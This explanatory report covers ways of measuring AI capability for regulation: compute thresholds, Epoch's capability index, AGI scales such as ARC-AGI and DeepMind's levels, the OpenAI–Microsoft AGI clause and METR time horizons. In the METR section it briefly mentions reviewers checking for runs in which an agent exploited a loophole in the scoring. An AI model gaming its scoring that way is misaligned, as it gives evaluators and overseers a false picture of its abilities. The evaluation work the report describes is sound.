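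The Commission does not seem to have used its power to update the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. On 28 July, a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, still listed the threshold as 10²⁵. The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, as announced in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

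Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would match the US states and fit the Act's wording, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It would also remove the duties that apply to models like Llama 3.1 405B, although they are as capable as before. Whether that is sensible depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to other models and to society's defences. A model that writes persuasive propaganda may matter less once everyone has a better one, and defences against hacking can improve. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a stronger one. Heim and Koessler accept that there are reasons to move a threshold in either direction, including how many people want to do harm and how well society has adapted.

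Experts were already divided in autumn 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 specialists, most of them from an OECD network, to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). It received 166 responses, though not every respondent answered every question.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
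| A developer that exceeds one should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Participants disagreed most over the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute. People in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Part of the gap may be because companies would have to undergo that scrutiny, but their staff may also have seen more examples of capable models trained with modest compute. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They collected the answers before most developers had begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, and a repeat of the survey would probably find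 less support for compute thresholds.

Participants most wanted any threshold to be verifiable by outsiders (1.56), and they also wanted it to be future-proof (1.47), which in the survey meant frequently updated. Compute does well on verifiability, but whether a compute threshold is kept up to date depends on the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a developer could apply the definition before training and whether outsiders could check the result, which favours keeping some measure of compute. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the number would take another statute, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold without one.

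## Combining benchmark scores into one capability index

A regulator can judge what a model can do more directly by testing it than by measuring the compute used to train it. A capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 data from the index, Kimi K2 scores 141 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 129, although Kimi K2 used a thirteenth of the training compute. The gap equals about ten months of recent progress by the leading models.

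### Why a single benchmark does not last

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent Space, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated. If a legislature had used Tier 4 to decide which models count as powerful, the test would have been useful for little more than a year. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

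*A benchmark is a sensor* explains why writing a better test does not avoid this problem. If 1,000 questions are all about equally hard, they reveal small differences between models near that level, but weaker models fail nearly all of them and stronger models pass nearly all. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the benchmark covers more models, but few of its questions are informative about any one model, so the results are noisy.

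A score can also be misleadingly high because of contamination, which means that the test questions, or very similar ones, were in the model's training data. OpenAI feared that exposure to old software vulnerabilities had affected results on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so it built a new version. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the original and 39% on the version covering June to August 2026. Contamination may explain part of that difference, but the newer items may also be harder.

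Even a fresh and difficult benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a combination of data and metrics "conceptualised as representing" certain tasks or abilities, but the designers may be mistaken about what their data represent.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) examined how well designers support such claims by having 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how it scored answers and what its designers concluded. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. In 27% of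 cases, the designers relied on material that was convenient to collect. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

Convenient material can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, mathematics exams taken without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that reuses their questions gives little evidence of whether a model can handle awkward numbers.

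Epoch's own checks of benchmarks have produced no better results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its latest reviews had found one benchmark sound and three flawed, and that too little had been published about four others to judge them. An index can cope with saturation by adding harder benchmarks, but it inherits most of the other faults of the tests it combines.

### From test scores to a capability score

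Exam boards often have to compare pupils who sat different papers. One tool for this is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI models:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

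C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise sharply over a narrow range of capability.

Suppose α = 1 and a model's capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, so C − D = 1. Its expected score is 73%. A successor with a capability one unit higher gets 88%. On a much easier benchmark, where C − D = 5 for the first model, the same improvement raises the score only from 99.3% to 99.8%. If each benchmark has 200 questions, the successor answers about 30 more correctly on the harder one but only about one more on the easier one, where a single mistake in the answer key could hide the improvement.

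Item response theory normally uses a model's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable. This makes the weighting of benchmarks somewhat arbitrary. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same.

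### Linking models that never took the same test

The equation can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The scores in this table are invented, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newer | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

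The older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and both can be set to zero. The middle model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3. The newer model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit above the difficulty, at 4. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for the newer model on the easy benchmark and about 5% for the older model on the hard one.

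These estimates depend on the middle model's scores. If contamination had raised its score on the easy benchmark from 88% to 95%, its estimated capability would be 3. That error would raise the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty to 4 and the newer model's estimated capability to 5, which is one unit too high.

Ho and colleagues reduced this risk by using many links. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer results. A program then adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

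The results do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Stretching the scale also changes no prediction if the slopes are reduced to match. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark from 2019. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 points on the index.

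### Scores, intervals and the trend

Ho and colleagues calculated the paper's error bars by moving one model's capability away from the best estimate until the total error grew by 5%. The public index instead uses bootstrapping, which means refitting to many randomly redrawn versions of the data and measuring how much the results vary. The table gives some scores from the September data, which Epoch AI published with 90% intervals.

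| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | None, because its score is fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Kimi K2 is clearly ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, but the last two models are too close to rank with confidence. Their intervals are about six points wide, or about five months of progress. The intervals also do not account for faults that most of the benchmarks share.

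In Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with it. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models not trained to reason this way, the top score rose by about 6 points a year. Extending the faster trend from September gives about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score is at the top of the interval.

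However, that comparison mixes two versions of the index. Epoch fits all the scores together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee analysed its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by November. A law with a threshold of 168 would have covered the model in November but not at the time of Lee's analysis, unless the law specified which version of the index to use.

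The scores give another estimate of how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. Ho and colleagues calculate that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year, which they consider higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. But their results for different model families range from no fall to a fiftyfold one, so the sixfold figure is only a rough guide.

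A regulator might also want the index to warn of a sudden acceleration in progress. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration. With that many false alarms, a detection might justify asking developers questions, but not imposing a duty on them.

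### A scale without a natural unit

Nobody has shown that ten points on the index represent the same improvement at every level of the scale, although Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

The S-shaped curve determines the spacing of the scale. With a slope of 1, it treats the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as equal gains in capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the first step would be a gain about three times as large as the last. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line version fitted the data about equally well, so choosing the S-curve's spacing over the straight line's requires a reason other than fit.

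Defenders of the index can reply that much of its value does not depend on the spacing between scores. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another does not change the order of the models. Applying a rule that compares a model with the most advanced ones, as the EU AI Act's test of "high-impact capabilities" does, mainly requires knowing that order. The upward trend would also remain, because the newest leading models would still be at the top.

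The speed of that trend is less certain. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and nearly always found an annual rise between 0.43 and 0.64 units on the paper's scale. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a few unusual benchmarks, but it does not answer the objection about spacing, because choosing different benchmarks does not test the shape of the curve. Steady progress on the index can look exponential on another scale. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

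Epoch AI at one point estimated that the top score's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, but part of this acceleration may come from a change in the tests. More than half of the benchmarks in the paper date from 2024 or later, and many of them test programming, mathematics or multi-step problems, which reasoning models are trained to do well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The evidence for faster progress is therefore stronger in mathematics and programming than in general.

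### One number for many abilities

An index rests on the assumption that models which do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. Epoch AI checked this by comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, which is high enough to make a single score informative. But some of the agreement may arise only because new models are better than old ones at almost everything, so a single score may be less useful for comparing two models released in the same month.

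A single score can hide differences between developers' models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their single scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests.

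Specialised models are the worst case for safety rules that rely on a general capability index. Epoch AI warns that such a model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model skilled only at designing toxins could therefore fall far below any general threshold. A rule about hacking would do better to use Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, which includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

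### Testing the index against Epoch's own work

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, but office work often can't be graded that way. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a test based on what Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Six models attempted 11 tasks that required gathering background information and using tools. The researchers judged the models' work by the standard they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores on the index, and both averaged 65% on this test.

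*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they roughly tied for first place on the index. None of the six models in this round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

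The 17-point gap is good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ in how useful they are to a particular employer. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general. With only 11 tasks, as in the October round, completely failing two that a rival did perfectly would produce a gap of about that size. The winner also changes with the choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, even though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

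For regulation, it matters more that no model met the employee standard. A model that scores 174 is ahead of its predecessors, but the score does not show which jobs it can do unaided. Finding that out requires testing the model on the job itself, whether the job is useful or dangerous.

### Who calculates the score

Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score. A powerful model will therefore not appear on the index if its developer uses it internally and publishes nothing. A law based on the index would have to require developers to run the tests, and even then scores would be available only after training.

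Developers may publish only their flattering results. To counter this, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues also found that models did better on benchmarks that leading developers advertise than on others, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress. The difference could have been due to chance. That is mildly reassuring, but in those years a high score brought good publicity and no legal duties. Nobody has tested how accurate the index would be if developers wanted low scores to avoid such duties.

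Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* says this version uses Epoch's method with additional results from internal benchmarks, and that Anthropic began including it in system cards with Claude Mythos Preview. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* says the data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

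The extra tests should help Anthropic tell its own models apart, especially after public benchmarks saturate. Outsiders cannot easily check the result, because the company has published the scores only as points on a graph. Anthropic had released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the first version of its scale mistakenly gave the value of 130 to the later one, which scores about 134 on Epoch's scale. Anthropic corrected the mistake in its next system card. The error was harmless in this case, but a four-point shift equals more than three months of progress at the current rate and could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

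## Scales that compare AI with human ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models with one another, but two common terms compare AI with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human beings across a wide range of mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. (The US government's "Super Intelligence", its new name for all AI, has nothing to do with either.)

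OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). Nobody could check that remark against the charter, which has no list of jobs and no standard for outperforming the people who do them. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such claims checkable.

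### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It turns this idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program. It receives observations and rewards, and chooses actions.
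- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that responds to those actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

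Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.2 overall. An agent that earns 0.2 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores only about 0.08.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The objection matters for safety because a task such as breaking into a bank's network takes a very long program to simulate, so success at it would add almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent able to learn in all the simpler environments would probably learn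 to break into networks too.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no procedure can find K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing whether each shorter candidate ever finishes running, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". More computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, but the tester never learns how close it is. Legg and Veness instead tested simple learning algorithms on randomly generated programs and were able to rank them. Even an exact score would not show whether an agent had reached human level, because the formula does not refer to people.

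### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance alone. A developer can train a program to play chess well with millions of practice games, but its skill at chess reveals little about how it would handle a new game. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

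Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. The winning entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner solved 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

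The third version replaces the puzzles with short games that come without instructions or a stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, scores each level of a game by comparing numbers of moves:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but fails the last scores 67%.

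| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The two setups differ in the harness, the software around the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning setting at "none". News reports, including one by Constantin's outlet, had compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, although the older model used the standard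 harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers. A safety rule should use the higher score, though, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose the settings that work best.

The foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn anything people can, as efficiently as they can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. This caution seems right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. They also count only moves, so the amount of thinking between moves does not affect the score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes.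 Chollet's original definition was also meant to account for what a model learned in training, but the score does not.

The ARC Prize Foundation replaces its tests as models master them. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027. New versions help researchers find what AI still cannot do, but a legislature that used "passes ARC-AGI" as a legal criterion would have to specify the version.

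### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that ranks AI by the share of people it outperforms. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | A simple rule-based program |
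| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | A grammar checker |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A second column in the original scale covers general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 of that column and nothing above it. They call a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, they judge a system by what it can do, whether or not it is conscious and whether or not anyone has deployed it. This last point is useful for safety rules, because a developer could not postpone a duty by keeping a powerful model in-house. (The same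 paper has a separate scale for autonomy.)

The scale is harder to apply, because a general system has to reach a level on "most" cognitive tasks and the paper provides neither a list of tasks nor a test. Suppose a regulator drew up 100 tasks, and a system beat the median skilled adult at 60 of them. On a plain reading of "most", it would be a Competent AGI even if it failed the other 40 completely. Choosing the tasks is also partly a judgment about which human activities matter, an issue that *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises about AGI definitions in general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the choice between "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels of generality instead.

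Percentiles also cannot measure how far a system surpasses the best human. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that would beat the first program every time are both at level 5, so the scale marks only where superintelligence begins.

### Ten domains and one average

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, provides the tests that the DeepMind scale lacks. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues chose what to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people. They adapted tests for ten domains, weighted the domains equally and added up the scores.

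| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

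These scores are a poor guide to current models. GPT-5 is 16 months old and 24 points behind the leader on Epoch's index.

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. A system with perfect scores in nine domains that could not store any new memories would get

(9 × 100% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent, and notes that many models have this limitation. They compensate by using very long inputs or looking things up in outside records.

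A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives the forgetful system 0%, because one zero makes the whole product zero. If the system's memory score rose to 1%, its geometric mean would jump to 63%, and at 10% it would be 79%, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. The geometric mean is too harsh to be useful for the two published profiles. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a zero for storing memories, so both would score 0% overall, although GPT-5 is plainly the better model. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining a range of averages, from lenient to strict.

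For a safety rule, the right average depends on the danger. A system that forgets everything overnight could still find a flaw in a power company's software in one afternoon, so 90% would reflect that danger better than 0%. For AI that runs a business for months without supervision, memory would be essential and the strict average would be more accurate. Lawmakers could also avoid averages by setting a minimum for each ability that a particular danger requires.

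### Profiles without a total

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) rate AI on nine scales and give no overall score. The scales cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, including learning and memory; critical thinking and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking); vision; the handling of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, with level 5 meaning full human equivalence. The first ratings put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

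The indicators are meant to help officials judge how AI will affect schools and jobs, so they include physical skills that the other scales leave out. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* describes the first release as a beta version for consultation. Each level has a written description of what systems can do "accurately and consistently", so a system that succeeds only occasionally should not qualify. But experts have to match AI to those descriptions, and two panels could disagree. A developer would struggle to predict a model's level before training it.

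*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, also divides intelligence into abilities. Its ten are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, problem solving, social cognition and executive functions such as planning. Testers would give an AI system tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and then work out where the system falls in the range of human results. Unlike the 2007 formula by Legg, who is also an author of this framework, the scale is based entirely on the human sample.

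Many of the tests did not exist when DeepMind announced the framework. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) launched a public competition to build the missing ones.

### Uneven abilities and the choice of people

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so a short test can reveal a good deal about what a person can do. This may not work for AI. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. A person who could not form lasting memories would never have learned the mathematics, but a model acquires its knowledge in training and may then stop learning. A test validated on people may therefore not measure the same ability in a model.

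This unevenness has persisted as models have improved. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", and Hong found that this model still missed Epoch's standard for an employee on every task. People are uneven too, as an advocate of a single AGI threshold could point out, but whether someone may perform surgery depends on the skills surgery requires, not on an average across unrelated subjects.

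The scales also compare AI with different people.

| Scale | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten members of the public for each game |
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the relevant skill |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult |
| OECD indicators | Human ability in general, as experts describe it |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | A demographically representative sample |

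The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. An AI system that reads chest X-rays correctly 70% of the time might outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample, because most people have never learned to read X-rays, and still be worse than nearly every radiologist. A hospital needs the comparison with radiologists. A representative sample is more suitable for abilities that almost everyone uses, such as following a conversation.

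ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of its games, but it kept any game that at least two of ten testers finished, so a typical person might fail many of them. The human baseline for each level also comes only from testers who completed it. If only two people finished the last level, the AI is compared with one of those two.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Under a contract with OpenAI, Microsoft, the company's largest early investor, would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original clause as a vague condition that OpenAI alone could declare met. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it.

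The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. This test is easier to apply than the others, but it measures commercial success rather than ability. A popular companion app could pass it, while a highly capable scientific model would fail if its developer gave it away.

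In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract. OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until that happened, Microsoft would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. But the companies also began to use fixed dates instead of AGI to decide when rights would end. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest.

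The panel would have stopped OpenAI from deciding for itself whether it had achieved AGI, but its members would still have had to decide what counted as AGI. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but they dropped the clause in April, before the panel had to decide, as Willison recounts.

Five months later Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from The New Stack in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He could use the term freely because no money depended on it any more. A safety law that imposed heavy duties on any company that had built AGI would give developers the opposite incentive to the one OpenAI had under its contract, and they would probably find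 reasons why their latest model fell short.

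## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, the evaluation organisation, times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses those times to measure the tasks' difficulty, not to rank AI against people. It then calculates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, and calls that length the agent's time horizon. The result is in minutes or hours, which an official can grasp more easily than 14 points on an index.

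### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, most of them in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about 56 minutes, and making a trading program run thirty times faster takes about eight hours.

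Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each agent, a model plus software that gives it tools, then tried every task about eight times. Each run is scored as either a success or a failure. METR now makes six runs per task and has reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a loophole in the scoring, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

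The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch's index. Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans.

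Suppose h is 120 minutes and β is 0.7. Each doubling of the task's length then lowers the agent's chances as follows:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the 80% horizon is 1.98 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, or about 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On the example curve, the 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

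The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

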